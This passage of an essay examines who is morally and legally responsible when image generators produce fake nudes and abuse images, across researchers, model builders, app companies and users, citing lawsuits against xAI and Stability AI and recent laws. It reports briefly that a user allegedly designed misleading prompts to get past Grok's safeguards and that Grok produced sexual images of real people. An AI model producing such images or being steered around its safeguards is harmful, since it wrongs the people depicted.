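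All four barriers apply to image generators. When the @Grok account apologised for one of its images, the apology came from a chatbot, which cannot be to blame for anything. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, add that machine learning makes the excuse about bugs more plausible, because even a good model makes some errors. It also increases the number of people involved, since many systems contain a pre-trained model that many people built. But Cooper and colleagues think tracing a harm through these layers is a solvable technical problem. The Tennessee plaintiffs took months to identify the models behind one app, but they made progress.

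Nissenbaum's most useful point is that somebody can clearly be to blame even when it is hard to see who. The analysts who studied the Therac-25 radiation machine called its overdoses "accidents" and said they did not wish to criticise anyone, but their account describes inadequate testing and an overconfident safety analysis. The manufacturer had reused software from earlier models, assuming it was safe because nobody had been hurt. The earlier machines had the same faults, but mechanical locks had prevented harm, and the designers left those locks out of the Therac-25. After a patient sued in 1985, the company made no special effort to warn other clinics. Nissenbaum thought this was an excellent starting point for assigning blame.

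Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart later defined the problem more narrowly in *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they say the problem arises when we can reasonably hold a group responsible for an outcome but cannot reasonably hold any individual responsible. Neither the Therac-25 case nor the Tennessee case would qualify if some of the people involved were negligent.

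### When no member is to blame

TU Delft's teaching material *The Problem of Many Hands* gives a possible example. A fire brigade uses suits made from a promising new material, which turns out to cause cancer when it touches washing powder. The man who cleans the suits dies. Four people's actions, including his own, led to his death, but none of the four was responsible for it. However, if none of them could have known about the danger, it is hard to see why the group should be responsible either, and the death may just have been bad luck.

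The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have studied cases in which a group's decision differs from every member's own view. Suppose a company has a rule that it will release an image generator if its training data is clean, its filter works and its staff can handle complaints. The three directors vote on each condition separately.

| | Is the data clean? | Does the filter work? | Can staff handle complaints? | Own view on release |
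|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | No | Against |
| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | Against |
| Director C | No | Yes | Yes | Against |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | The rules require release |

Each condition passes by two votes to one, so the company releases a model that all three directors think it should hold back. If the release goes badly, each director can truthfully say they opposed it, but the company chose to go ahead despite hearing a warning about every condition. List and Pettit argue that we should hold such a group responsible in its own right, partly because people could otherwise set up organisations to do harm that nobody would have to answer for.

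The directors may be less innocent than they seem. Any of them could have asked for a final vote, and somebody wrote rules that did not provide for one. If they could have foreseen this kind of result, they were at fault, and there is no gap between the group's responsibility and its members'. A gap exists only if everyone's ignorance was blameless, which is unlikely in a company that sells an undressing app.

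Closing such gaps may also have the drawback of fragmenting responsibility. In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees show that in a large class of situations, a group without a dictator can rule out outcomes for which nobody is responsible only if it lets different people be responsible for different features of an outcome. Responsibility for a fake nude divides in roughly this way. The builder is responsible for what the model can draw, the host for who can access the model, and the user for the choice of person shown.

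### Is blame a fixed sum?

Dividing an outcome into features does not mean dividing a fixed amount of blame. In 2010 a group concerned with computer ethics began writing "The Rules", a short statement of principles that more than 50 people from nine countries had signed by 2012. *Moral Responsibility for Computing Artifacts* (Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf, 2012) prints all five rules. Under Rule 1, people who design, develop or deploy a computing artifact are morally responsible for its foreseeable effects, and they share this responsibility with anyone who knowingly uses it. Under Rule 2, this shared responsibility "is not a zero-sum game", and nobody's responsibility shrinks simply because more people become involved.

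Blame for a wrong plausibly isn't a fixed amount divided among the people involved. Suppose the blame for a fake nude always came to 100 units. A man who made the picture alone would bear all 100, but if he talked nine friends into helping him equally, he would bear only 10. It isn't believable that he could get rid of most of his blame by drawing other people into the wrong. Nor is it believable that the police would have to think better of him if they later discovered that the app's owner had ignored hundreds of complaints, which a fixed total would also imply.

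Blame has no fixed total because it depends on what each person did, knew and cared about. The app owner's indifference to the victim does not make the user any less cruel. Donald Gotterbarn, in another article in Weckert's anthology, says that software teams which spread the blame around make a "paradoxical denial", because they list what everyone did wrong and then conclude that nobody is responsible.

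Rule 2 includes the word "simply" because the involvement of other people sometimes does reduce blame. If a builder has promised to screen every request and has a good record of doing so, a small app company may reasonably rely on that screening. If the screening fails, the company is less to blame than one that checked nothing, but only because it took more care. Under Rule 2, people are also answerable only for effects they could reasonably foresee, so the responsibility of an app's owner may differ greatly from that of a method's inventor.

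Other people's guilt can even add to what someone is to blame for. *Being implicated*, a paper on guilt and indignation, describes a case in which a large group of people pour a paint solvent into a lake because a normally reliable source has wrongly told them it is safe. They pour in enough to kill the fish many times over. Adam adds a little of the same solvent, knowing it is toxic. According to the paper, we can fittingly be indignant with him for his recklessness but not for the death of the fish. If everyone had known the solvent was toxic, we could fittingly be indignant with each of them, including Adam, for the deaths too.

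This judgement about Adam is debatable, since his solvent helped kill the fish. But if blame for the deaths had a fixed total, Adam would bear all of it as the only person at fault, and he would bear less if the others were guilty too. Their guilt should instead increase his blame.

Compensation works differently because it depends on the victim's loss, which does have a total. Suppose therapy and legal fees cost a victim $90,000, and the user, the app company and the builder are all at fault. If the app company pays all of it, the other two owe her nothing for those costs, though they may owe the company a contribution. If each of the three paid $90,000, she would receive three times her loss. So the more one party pays, the less the others owe her, and Rule 2 would be false if it were about compensation.

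The Wyoming case shows how sharing damages differs from sharing blame. The stepfather died, so unless his estate can pay, either somebody else pays his part of the damages or the victim doesn't receive it. Courts have rules for this, such as joint and several liability. But no rule could transfer his blame to xAI, which did not become any guiltier when he died.

Some duties to repair a harm resemble compensation, in that once one party fulfills them, the others no longer have to. For example, once a host has deleted a picture from its server, nobody else needs to delete that copy. Other duties apply to each party separately. If one company blocks its app from making a fake nude of a particular girl, other companies must still block theirs from doing so.

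### The previous or next person in the chain

People who build AI systems often think that responsibility lies with someone else in the supply chain. In *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects. Most acknowledged that AI systems could do harm, but they nearly always thought that someone outside their own team should deal with it.

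Widder and Nafus attribute this largely to modularity, the practice of building software from self-contained parts so that people can work on one part without knowing the details of the rest. Modularity is useful, but it also encourages engineers to treat the people upstream and downstream of them as outside their concern.

Engineers furthest from the user tended to say their work was too general for them to be responsible for anything. One compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment, which a customer uses to make gun barrels. An engineer in the middle of the chain had built a translation system from existing parts to demonstrate its speed and accuracy. He did not take full responsibility for the software he had built on, because others had written it. He expected the next engineer to know about bias and said final responsibility lay with the client.

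But people close to the client also passed responsibility on. A technical lead at a company that made virtual-reality software for defence firms was glad that programme managers dealt with customers, because this let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects". He also worried about relying on Facebook's equipment because he did not trust the company. Each of these positions is understandable, but if everyone in a chain takes one, nobody deals with the social effects.

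The usual corrective is a checklist on which engineers list every way their system could do harm. Widder and Nafus think this fails because engineers can't see and control the whole chain. They prefer the anthropologist Lucy Suchman's idea of "located accountability", which starts with what people can see and change from their own position, and with their relationships with the people next to them. A model builder would then ask something like "which firms are buying access, what have they told us, and what could we make harder for them?" instead of "what could anyone ever do with this?"

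One of the engineers had already done something like this. His team provided tools for detecting whether a picture contains a face, and removed the parts that made the tools too easy to adapt for identifying whose face it was. He knew people could still train an identification system themselves, but they would have to do more work. The makers of the face-swapping program that Widder studied earlier had treated control as all or nothing when they rejected a filter because people could remove it.

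Widder and Nafus suggest several ways to build on such efforts. Engineers could add what they know about a model's flaws to a document that travels with it. Customers could ask suppliers how they obtained their data, as buyers of physical goods often do. Most radically, developers could stop making general-purpose parts and build software with the people who will use it. One such project involved 19 months of weekly meetings with community health workers to design a patient intake form.

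The study is good evidence of how engineers talk about responsibility, but it can't show how much harm their attitudes cause. It was small, the researchers found some participants through existing contacts, and a loss of profit or status may explain some of the behaviour better than modularity does. Modularity also isn't wrong in itself. A builder may leave a safety check to a deployer that has agreed to do it and is able to, but the builder is to blame if it merely assumes that somebody will do it.

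### Can a chain or a field be responsible as a group?

Some philosophers think a group can be responsible in a sense that goes beyond the blame individuals and companies bear for their own conduct. Marion Smiley, in *From Moral Agency to Collective*, argues that collective responsibility belongs to a group as an undifferentiated whole, so it cannot be just the responsibility that individuals share. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility*, others hold that only individual human beings can be morally responsible.

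A company is the easiest case for group responsibility. Peter French argued from the late 1970s that a corporation can be a moral agent because it has a decision structure, with roles and rules that determine when an employee's act counts as the company's own. List and Pettit require that a group face a morally significant choice, be able to judge its options, and control what it does. X met these conditions in early January 2026 because it knew what Grok was doing, could have switched the feature off, and had people with the authority to decide.

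One objection to holding a company responsible is that it has no feelings and so cannot feel guilt. Another is that any punishment falls on people, including employees who may have opposed the decision. Thompson makes the second point, but he also observes that we can fine and condemn an organisation whether or not it is a moral agent. The best reason to treat a company as responsible is that it can change its policies in response to criticism and still exists after the people who made a decision have left. Blaming the company doesn't reduce the blame of any executives who were at fault, so there is still reason to ask who they were.

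A large machine-learning conference is also organised, though more loosely. It has chairs, rules and a procedure for accepting papers, so it can be responsible for the questions on its author checklist and for ignoring a reviewer's warning. But the chairs change from year to year, thousands of reviewers make most of the judgements separately, and authors can post a rejected paper online. So List and Pettit's account applies better to a conference's policies than to the later use of the papers it accepts.

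The researchers, Stability AI, the app's owner and the user behind a fake nude are not a group agent. They never decided anything together, and most of them did not know the others existed. People in machine learning share more, including journals and habits, but the field has no membership list and nobody can decide on its behalf.

Virginia Held argued in 1970 that even a random collection of people can sometimes be responsible. If passengers on an underground train watch one man attack another and could easily stop him together, they are responsible for doing nothing, because it is obvious what they should do. In another example, passers-by try to rescue a man trapped in a collapsed building but cannot agree on how to do it. Held thought they may be responsible for failing to organise themselves to choose a method, even if they are not responsible for failing to choose the right one.

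The second example is a reasonable model for machine learning. In 2018, researchers could have set up a way to decide whether to withhold work on generating realistic faces, publish it with a detector or carry on as before, even though the right choice was not obvious. Van de Poel and colleagues also allow for such duties. They describe collections of people who have no common aim but whom we can reasonably expect to form a group to prevent harm. Their case study is a manure-processing plant in the Netherlands that involved farmers, agricultural organisations and a government ministry.

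Held's passengers, however, can see and talk to one another, whereas a doctoral student cannot organise a worldwide field. The student can support a proposal, raise the subject in a review or ask a conference to act. If the duty is to do things like these, it belongs to individuals, and it is heavier for a conference chair or the head of a laboratory than for a student. It is then unclear what we add by saying that the field was also responsible.

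Iris Marion Young's social connection model fits a loosely organized field better because it does not require the field to be an agent. Young, a political philosopher, developed it in the 2000s with clothing sweatshops as a main example. People who buy cheap shirts do nothing unusual and are mostly not to blame for conditions in the factories, but they take part in the system that produces those conditions. Young thought taking part gave them a forward-looking responsibility to work with others to change the system. How much each person should do depends on their power, benefit from the system, interest in change and ability to act through existing groups.

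Researchers who published general methods for generating images were likewise following the accepted practices of their field, which rewarded general techniques, free code and impressive pictures and gave people little reason to study misuse. On Young's view, a researcher who did nothing wrong can still have a duty to help change those practices. The duty would be greatest for those with influence over conferences, funding and hiring, and for those whose careers have benefited most.

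Young's model would be a poor fit for a nudify service, whose owner should stop and compensate the victims whether or not anyone else reforms. Young agreed that ordinary blame and liability still apply to such wrongdoers. Her model also gives victims a share of the responsibility for change, which is uncomfortable to tell a schoolgirl whose classmates have shared fake pictures of her. Young included victims because they have the strongest interest in reform and often understand the problem best, but those are better reasons to listen to them than to give them a duty.

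Martha Nussbaum raised a more serious objection in her foreword to Young's last book. If responsibility always looks forward, people who do nothing this year can still act next year, so they never become blameworthy. Nussbaum is surely right that their inaction should eventually count against them. A conference chair who learned about sexual deepfakes in 2018 did not have to fix the problem that year. But if the same person was still setting the rules in 2026 and had never raised the subject, they would be to blame, however many colleagues had also stayed silent.

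## How do courts and legislatures divide liability along the chain?

A conference chair who ignores sexual deepfakes for eight years may deserve blame, but a victim could not sue over it. A court needs an identifiable defendant, a legal wrong and usually a loss that money can partly repair. Within those limits, judges and juries routinely quantify each party's share of responsibility for a harm. Their practice helps test the moral arguments because it shows which distinctions people still rely on when money is at stake. It cannot settle those arguments, since a legal rule may exist only to shorten trials or make insurance cheaper.

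### When one wrongdoer cannot pay

Under comparative fault, a jury assigns each party a percentage of the fault. Suppose a fake nude costs a girl $100,000, and the jury assigns 60% of the fault to the user, 30% to the app company and 10% to the model builder. The user has no money, so how much she receives depends on a further rule.

| Rule | App company pays | Builder pays | She receives |
|---|---|---|---|
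| Several liability: each party owes only its own share | $30,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| Several liability, with the user's share reallocated | $75,000 | $25,000 | $100,000 |
| Joint and several liability: each party owes the whole sum until she has been paid | Up to $100,000 | Up to $100,000 | $100,000 |

Under joint and several liability, a company that pays more than its share can claim the excess from the others. But if the app company is bankrupt, the builder pays everything and recovers nothing. The rule puts the risk of a wrongdoer's bankruptcy on the other wrongdoers rather than on the victim, which seems fairer.

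The usual objection to joint and several liability is that plaintiffs will look for a rich defendant who played a small part. Many US states have restricted the rule for this reason. Tennessee abandoned it for most negligence cases in 1992. California keeps it for economic losses, such as therapy bills, but not for pain and suffering.

Comparing fault is especially awkward when one party meant to do harm. A jury might assign 95% of the fault to a man who set out to abuse a girl and 5% to a company that neglected its filter, so the company would pay less if his conduct was worse. Tennessee's Supreme Court rejected this result in *Turner v. Jordan* (1997), which concerned a psychiatrist who had not protected a nurse from a dangerous patient. It held that defendants cannot reduce their share by blaming a deliberate wrong if they were negligent because they failed to guard against the risk of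 that wrong. This is close to Zimmerman's view that a later choice excuses less when it is easy to foresee. The rule helps a victim only if the company had a duty to protect her, and whether model builders have that duty is the main point in dispute.

Juries have no formula for dividing responsibility into percentages. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) discusses *K.G.M. v. Meta*, in which a young woman blamed Instagram and YouTube for harm she suffered as a child. The jury assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube's owner, Google. Another jury might have chosen 60% and 40%. The percentages were used to divide the damages, and they can serve that purpose even if they don't measure anything.

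### The case against SpaceXAI and Stability AI

The five plaintiffs in the Tennessee class action accuse both companies of producing child sexual abuse material, benefiting from sex trafficking, negligence, defective design and creating a public nuisance, Michigan Public reported. They rely partly on Masha's Law, which lets victims of certain federal child-exploitation crimes sue for damages. They propose two nationwide classes, according to Lieff Cabraser. One covers people whose childhood photographs someone turned into sexual images with Grok, and the other those whose photographs went through apps built on Stability AI's models.

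The claims do not fit the two companies equally well. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, allegedly generated the images on its own servers, so "producing" is at least a natural description of what it did. The plaintiffs also allege that it obstructed the police. Their lawyers say the national clearinghouse that receives the company's reports found that law enforcement could not use 90% of them because they left out information about the user.

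The case against Stability AI, which never handled the girls' photographs, depends on what the company did before release. CyberScoop reports the allegation that the company released the first Stable Diffusion with open weights although it knew that the training data included abuse images. The complaint also alleges that a model able to make sexual images "would foreseeably be used" for child abuse material unless it had safeguards. These allegations fit claims of negligence and defective design much better than a claim that the company produced abuse material.

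Stability AI told NPR, in a report carried by Michigan Public, that any suggestion that safety was not a top priority was "categorically wrong". SpaceXAI did not respond to reporters, but it made its position clear in July when it sued Terry Harwood, a South Carolina man facing charges of sexually exploiting minors, for allegedly using Grok to make abuse images. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes this as apparently the first case an AI company has brought against a user over its own system's output. In the complaint, the company calls Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control" and accuses Harwood of designing misleading prompts to get past its safeguards, according to Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok*.

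If Harwood defeated serious safeguards, the company is less at fault for his images. That would not reduce its fault for images that other people obtained simply by asking. The two lawsuits do not conflict, since a court can hold both a user and a company liable for the same picture.

Four other people have brought a separate proposed class action in San José, and SpaceXAI wants it moved to Texas and paused during related criminal proceedings, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026). The company says three of the plaintiffs accepted X's terms of service, which require disputes to be heard in Texas. The fourth is a woman whose father allegedly used Grok on her childhood pictures, and nobody claims she ever used X. Like her, victims of fake nudes usually have no agreement with anyone in the chain.

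In another proposed class action, the plaintiff alleges that xAI trains Grok on its own abusive output, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. Law360's *Pa. School, AI Cos. Sued Over Deepfakes Of Female Students* reports that families in Pennsylvania have sued a private school and several unnamed AI companies over fake images of at least 59 girls. They allege that the school stood by while boys made the pictures. Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) reports that two state attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies on 23 November. The Tennessee plaintiffs' accusations against both companies remain unproven, and a class action that began in March is normally far from trial by December.

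Generative-AI companies may not be able to use social networks' usual defence, Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act. It shields a platform from liability for what other people post. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that a federal judge in California declined to apply it to ads that Meta's generative AI had helped to write, but applied it to a claim that Facebook's algorithms had amplified similar ads. The plaintiffs lost in both cases, despite the ruling on AI. The judge distinguished sharply between making content and spreading it. Morally the distinction is less sharp, because a site that promotes a fake nude to a whole school can harm the person depicted more than the software that made it does.

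### Google and a co-inventor of the transformer

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, filed in Florida in 2024, Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot on the Character.AI app, killed himself. The defendants were the company, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and, further up the chain, Google, which did not run the app. In May 2025 the judge let most of the claims go ahead, including claims that Google had supplied a component of the product and had aided and abetted the company. Hilbert explains that Google remained a defendant because it had allegedly contributed the underlying technology while knowing the risks. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the allegation was true.

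Shazeer co-wrote "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind almost all of today's chatbots. Garcia sued him over the company he founded and the product it offered to teenagers, not for inventing the method. His seven co-authors would have been just as exposed to a claim over publishing the transformer, and she brought no such claim against them.

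Google's position was closer to an inventor's, but still some way from it. Google had allegedly helped one particular company despite having warnings about this kind of product, whereas an inventor who publishes a paper helps whoever reads it. That difference matters in the law of secondary liability, which covers people who contribute to somebody else's wrong. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that social networks had not aided a terrorist attack merely by offering the attackers' organisation the same services as everyone else, because aiding required conscious and culpable participation.

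Copyright law has similar rules. In 1984 the Supreme Court protected the makers of video recorders from liability for customers' illegal copying, because the machines had substantial lawful uses. In 2005 it held that the file-sharing company Grokster could be liable because the company had promoted illegal copying. So the courts consider a tool's main use and whether its maker induced the misuse, two of the features that keep an earlier party morally responsible for what others freely do.

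Publishing is not a complete defence. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the families of three murder victims sued the publisher of a manual for contract killers, which the murderer had followed. The publisher conceded, for the sake of argument, that it had intended to help criminals, and a federal appeals court let the case proceed. The manual and a paper on diffusion models are both publications, but they differ greatly in purpose and uses.

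### Duties that depend on role

Legislatures can avoid some of these disputes by giving each role its own duties, but their names for the roles may differ from those used here. The EU's AI Act calls the developer of a system its "provider" and the organisation that uses it a "deployer" (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026, *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*). A company that sells an undressing app under its own name would usually be a provider under the Act, but it is a deployer in the sense used here.

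| Law | Who has duties or faces penalties | Timing | Someone who only publishes a method |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | People who knowingly publish intimate images without consent, including synthetic ones; platforms that host them | Crimes since May 2025; platforms' duties since May 2026 | Not covered |
| EU AI Act | Providers and professional users of AI systems | In force since August 2024, applying in stages | Not covered; research also has an exemption |
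| Revised EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers of products, including software and components | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | Not covered |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | People who create, or ask others to create, fake intimate images of adults | This offence since February 2026 | Not covered |
| UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 | People who make or supply tools designed for such images or for child abuse images | Passed in 2026 | Covered only if the publication is itself designed for abuse |

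The Take It Down Act applies late in the chain. It requires a platform to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person in it, but places no duty on the builder of the model. It also does not punish an adult who makes a fake nude of another adult and keeps it to himself. British law does punish this, which fits Kirkpatrick's view that making such an image is wrong even if the image is never shared.

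In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to add a ban on nudifying systems to the AI Act, with compliance due by 2 December. The agreed ban covers systems intended to make sexual images of people without their consent, and systems that companies put on the market without reasonable safeguards against making such images. The second part matters more for companies like SpaceXAI, because they can break the rule with a general chatbot that nobody designed for abuse.

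The Act's research exemption covers models made solely for scientific research, and research on any model before it goes on the market. Inventors hardly need it, because a method is neither a system nor a model. A laboratory that publishes a paper and later sells a product based on it still has a provider's duties for that product.

The Product Liability Directive is the most useful of these laws for a victim seeking compensation. She need not prove that the manufacturer was careless, only that the product was defective and injured her, and medically recognised psychological harm counts. If more than one company is liable, they are jointly and severally liable, so she can recover the full amount from any of them. A court may not reduce a company's liability because a third party, such as the user, contributed to the harm. But the directive excludes free, open-source software supplied outside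 any commercial activity, so a hobbyist who shares a model of an actress would probably not be liable under it. Under its preamble, information, including mere source code, is not a product, which would be enough to exclude Isola and colleagues' paper and the pix2pix code.

Some US states have gone further than Congress. Minnesota passed a "Nudification Ban" that was due to take effect on 1 August 2026, and xAI asked a federal court to stop the state from enforcing it against the company. The court refused to act before the law took effect, noting in its *xAI TRO Order* (2026) that xAI had waited nearly three months to ask. The court decided only that there was no emergency and left xAI's objections to the law for later.

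The British offences come closest to covering a person who only publishes. Besides the rules on tools, Britain has an offence of possessing a manual on how to abuse children, which Parliament has extended to guides on making abuse images with AI. DreamBooth is not such a guide, but a person who writes a tutorial on using it to make abuse images of a child risks prosecution.

### Hilbert's five layers

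Hilbert, who studies communication at the University of California, Davis, thinks that a single principle underlies the court cases. Every machine-learning system begins with an objective function, the quantity that training tries to raise or lower, and some person has to choose it. People make further choices at each later stage. He therefore treats an output as the product of five layers of human intention:

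| Layer | What people decide | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | What the system optimises for | Investors and developers |
| 1 | The training data, the architecture and the corrections during training | The developer |
| 2 | The audience, the safeguards and the setting in which people use the system | The provider or deployer |
| 3 | The particular request | The user |
| 4 | Whether to watch for harm after release and correct it | Operators and users |

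At each layer, a court would ask whether the intention was that party's, whether the party's choices caused a foreseeable harm, and how large its share of liability should be. A party is more responsible the more specific its intention was and the easier the harm was to foresee. Hilbert compares a die that can land only one way, whose maker knew the result, with a fair die, whose maker chose only the odds and is responsible for harmful results to the extent that they were foreseeable.

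For a fake nude, this ranks the parties in much the same order as the moral argument does. The user wants a picture of one particular woman, the nudify company wants pictures of that kind, and the builder of a general-purpose model wants it to be able to draw almost anything. Hilbert's reasoning also explains why SpaceXAI cannot excuse itself by saying that it never chose a particular image, since it did choose the conditions under which Grok would produce such images.

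His treatment of warnings works less well here. He suggests that if a die is dangerous only after a rare run of throws, a clear warning might shift responsibility from its designer to the person who throws it, and he suggests something similar about open models. This is reasonable when the person who reads the warning is the one at risk. In this case, the man who saw Stable Diffusion's licence was a danger to the girl in the picture, who never saw it.

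Hilbert admits four gaps in the present law. It is hard to prove what went wrong inside an opaque model, so he suggests presuming a defect unless the company shows that it took adequate care. Some harms emerge only after release, and the courts are slow. It is also unclear who owes what share when one company supplies the data, a second trains the model, a third fine-tunes it and a fourth offers it to the public.

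For that last gap, he points to existing schemes. US law makes polluters liable for cleaning up a toxic site, and a polluter that wants a smaller share must show why it should have one. Nuclear operators contribute to a common insurance fund. A tax on every vaccine dose funds compensation for injuries, and about 60% of the awards come from settlements in which the government does not find that the vaccine caused the injury. A similar fund for victims of fake nudes could pay them quickly, even when nobody can identify the model. But this speed would come from not determining who was to blame, and careful and careless companies would pay the same fees unless someone adjusted them.

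When a court must set shares, Hilbert says they should be proportional to how much each party's intention shaped the output. He gives no unit for measuring this, so his proposal has the same problem as the formulas for degrees of causation. Reed and colleagues would allocate responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. Their list is good, but they don't assign weights to the factors. Under either proposal, a jury would know what to consider but would still have to use its own judgement to set the percentages.

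The inventor of a method has no obvious place in the five layers. Hilbert cites Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarial training as an example of an objective that a researcher selects, which suggests layer 0. But he distinguishes a goal from an intention, which is a person's act of choosing the goal and standing behind it. Goodfellow's group chose the adversarial objective for the models it trained on digits and faces, and the maker of DeepNude chose it for his own purpose five years later. On this reading, the inventor gave builders another objective to choose from, and layer 0 of DeepNude belongs to its maker.

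Hilbert's own grading would leave the inventor with very little responsibility, although his claim that the chain of intention never breaks may encourage tracing responsibility back past the builder's choice to whoever made that choice possible. The objective in Ho and colleagues' method is to predict the noise in a picture, whether the picture shows a church or a nude. Sexual content enters with the training data at layer 1, so for image generators, layer 0 contains hardly any of the intention that matters, whoever the inventor is.

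### Why the law may stop before inventors

The law has reasons not to hold inventors liable, whether or not they did anything wrong. The first is to protect free inquiry. If researchers could be sued for whatever others did with their papers, cautious people would withhold useful work along with the dangerous kind, and courts would have to judge which research was worth the risk. US law protects much cruel speech for similar reasons, but this protection doesn't imply that the cruelty is innocent.

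Proof is another obstacle. A woman who sued Ho and colleagues would have to trace one picture back through an app, a fine-tuned model and Stable Diffusion to their 2020 paper, and then show that some reasonable precaution in the paper would have prevented the harm to her. She would almost certainly fail. Her failure would show that the link was too weak for a court to act on, but the researchers could still have been careless.

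Liability would also be a poor deterrent for inventors. A company that sells access to a model can pay for safeguards out of its revenue and improve them when something goes wrong. Inventors who release a method for free earn little from its good uses and cannot control the bad ones, so their surest way to avoid a lawsuit would be to publish nothing. That is a strong argument against making them pay damages, but a much weaker one against expecting them to spend an afternoon thinking about misuse or to add a warning. An inventor who does neither has broken none of the laws described here.

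## What, if anything, do inventors of methods owe?

An inventor who publishes a way of generating images and never considers misuse breaks no law. She may still fall short morally, or owe something to people later harmed with her method. The most lenient view is that she owes the world only honest science. Others hold that she must take care before publishing, that she has duties after a harm even if she did take care, or that she must answer for the bad uses if she accepts credit for the good ones.

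### Honest science and nothing more

Robert Oppenheimer, who led the project that built the first atomic bomb, said that when you see something "technically sweet" you go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only afterwards. In *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, the philosopher Thomas Douglas (2014) calls the view behind such remarks scientific isolationism. Isolationists think people may decide what to research and publish without morally assessing how others will use the results. This differs from the view that governments should leave scientists alone, since a researcher who is free to publish may still have good reason not to.

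Thomas Douglas begins with a presumption against isolationism. We expect a firm that sells cleaning chemicals to consider whether its customers will make illegal drugs with them, and scientific knowledge, like those chemicals, has good and bad uses. Even if knowledge is valuable in itself, that would justify isolationism only if its value outweighed everything else, in which case we should also be moving money from hospitals to laboratories. Uncertainty about how knowledge will be used is not a sufficient excuse either. A government cannot predict where weapons sold into a civil war will end up, yet few people think it may ignore the question.

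The best argument for isolationism is that moral work, like other work, goes better when people divide it. A doctor does her best for the patient in front of her and leaves others to allocate the health budget fairly. Similarly, inventors could concentrate on science while a specialist body assessed misuse. Its staff would know more about security and ethics than the inventors, and could assess a whole type of research at once.

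Douglas has two objections. First, the arrangement works only if someone else considers how people might misuse results, and when he wrote, most ethics boards and funders did not. That is still largely true of image generation, where the recent laws cover products and pictures but not methods. Second, even with a good regulator, it would be safer for scientists to make a quick check of their own whenever a risk is clear and severe, because they would seldom need to and it would take little effort.

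He therefore accepts only that scientists may usually ignore misuse if regulators are doing their part. An inventor who worked on image generation in 2014 might have claimed this exemption by arguing that the risk was not yet clear, but one who in 2022 published a way to put a chosen person into new pictures could not.

Lev and Keren (2025), in *Addressing the risks of dual use research*, also reject isolationism, but they warn against leaving everything to scientists, who have biases and blind spots when they weigh the risks of their own work. They would have scientists share the job with someone better placed to assess the risks impartially. On this view, an inventor's main task is to notice a possible danger and tell somebody, which is a much smaller burden than deciding alone whether to make her method public.

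Computing has had its own version of this dispute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Ladd and Donald Gotterbarn wanted less attention to blame and punishment and more to "positive responsibility", meaning what professionals ought to do. Stieb (2008), in *A critique of positive responsibility in computing*, calls this vague and impossible to live up to. He argues that it obliges programmers to satisfy social needs that nobody has the authority to define, and that it confuses efficient engineering with moral engineering. Gotterbarn replied that this was not his view. Stieb's complaint would be fair against anyone who expected inventors to prevent all misuse, but it has little force against a duty as definite as writing a paragraph about who could get hurt.

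### Care before publication

Biologists have argued about such duties for longer, because terrorists might use their results. In *Taking Due Care*, Kuhlau, Eriksson and colleagues (2008) concluded that life scientists have a duty to consider how their research could cause harm, to control access to sensitive materials and knowledge, and to report activities that worry them, but no general duty to prevent bioterrorism. Kuhlau and colleagues limit the duties they recognize to harm that meets five criteria. The table applies these criteria to the paper that introduced adversarial networks and to DreamBooth, a fine-tuning method that teaches a generator to depict a particular subject.

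| The harm must be | Adversarial networks (2014) | DreamBooth (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Within the scientist's professional responsibility | Partly: the group decided what to publish but not what others built | The same |
| Within the scientist's ability to prevent | Barely: nobody could test for misuse of a generator that could not yet make convincing photographs | Partly: the group could test the method on people, add a warning and keep its code private |
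| Reasonably foreseeable | Not in any detail | Yes, after the face-swaps of 2017 and DeepNude |
| Greater than the benefits | No, on what anyone knew then | Unclear |
| Not easier to cause by other means | No: Photoshop was far easier | Mostly yes: little else let an amateur put a chosen private person into any scene |

The 2014 paper does not meet the last three criteria, so under this test Goodfellow and colleagues had no duty to do more than they did. DreamBooth comes much closer to meeting them all, and the main doubt is how its harms compare with its benefits.

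It makes more sense to consider each precaution separately, comparing its burden with the harm it might prevent, than to weigh a method's harm against all its benefits. Weighing the totals would excuse the inventor of a very useful method from even the easiest precaution. Writing a warning takes an afternoon, while keeping the idea secret deprives everyone of the method. Judging precautions this way is close to ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which may be all we need. Kuhlau and colleagues proposed that the scientific community must take precautions whenever there is serious and credible concern about a threat. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of risky experiments on viruses, reports that the philosopher Steve Clarke asked why a proper cost-benefit analysis wouldn't already recommend this.

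By that standard, the DreamBooth group should have considered misuse, warned about it, and perhaps kept its code private, but had no duty to suppress the idea. The group did most of this. Google did not release the code, and the paper acknowledges that malicious people might use generated images to mislead viewers. But the paper does not mention sexual images, which wrong the woman in them even if no viewer is misled.

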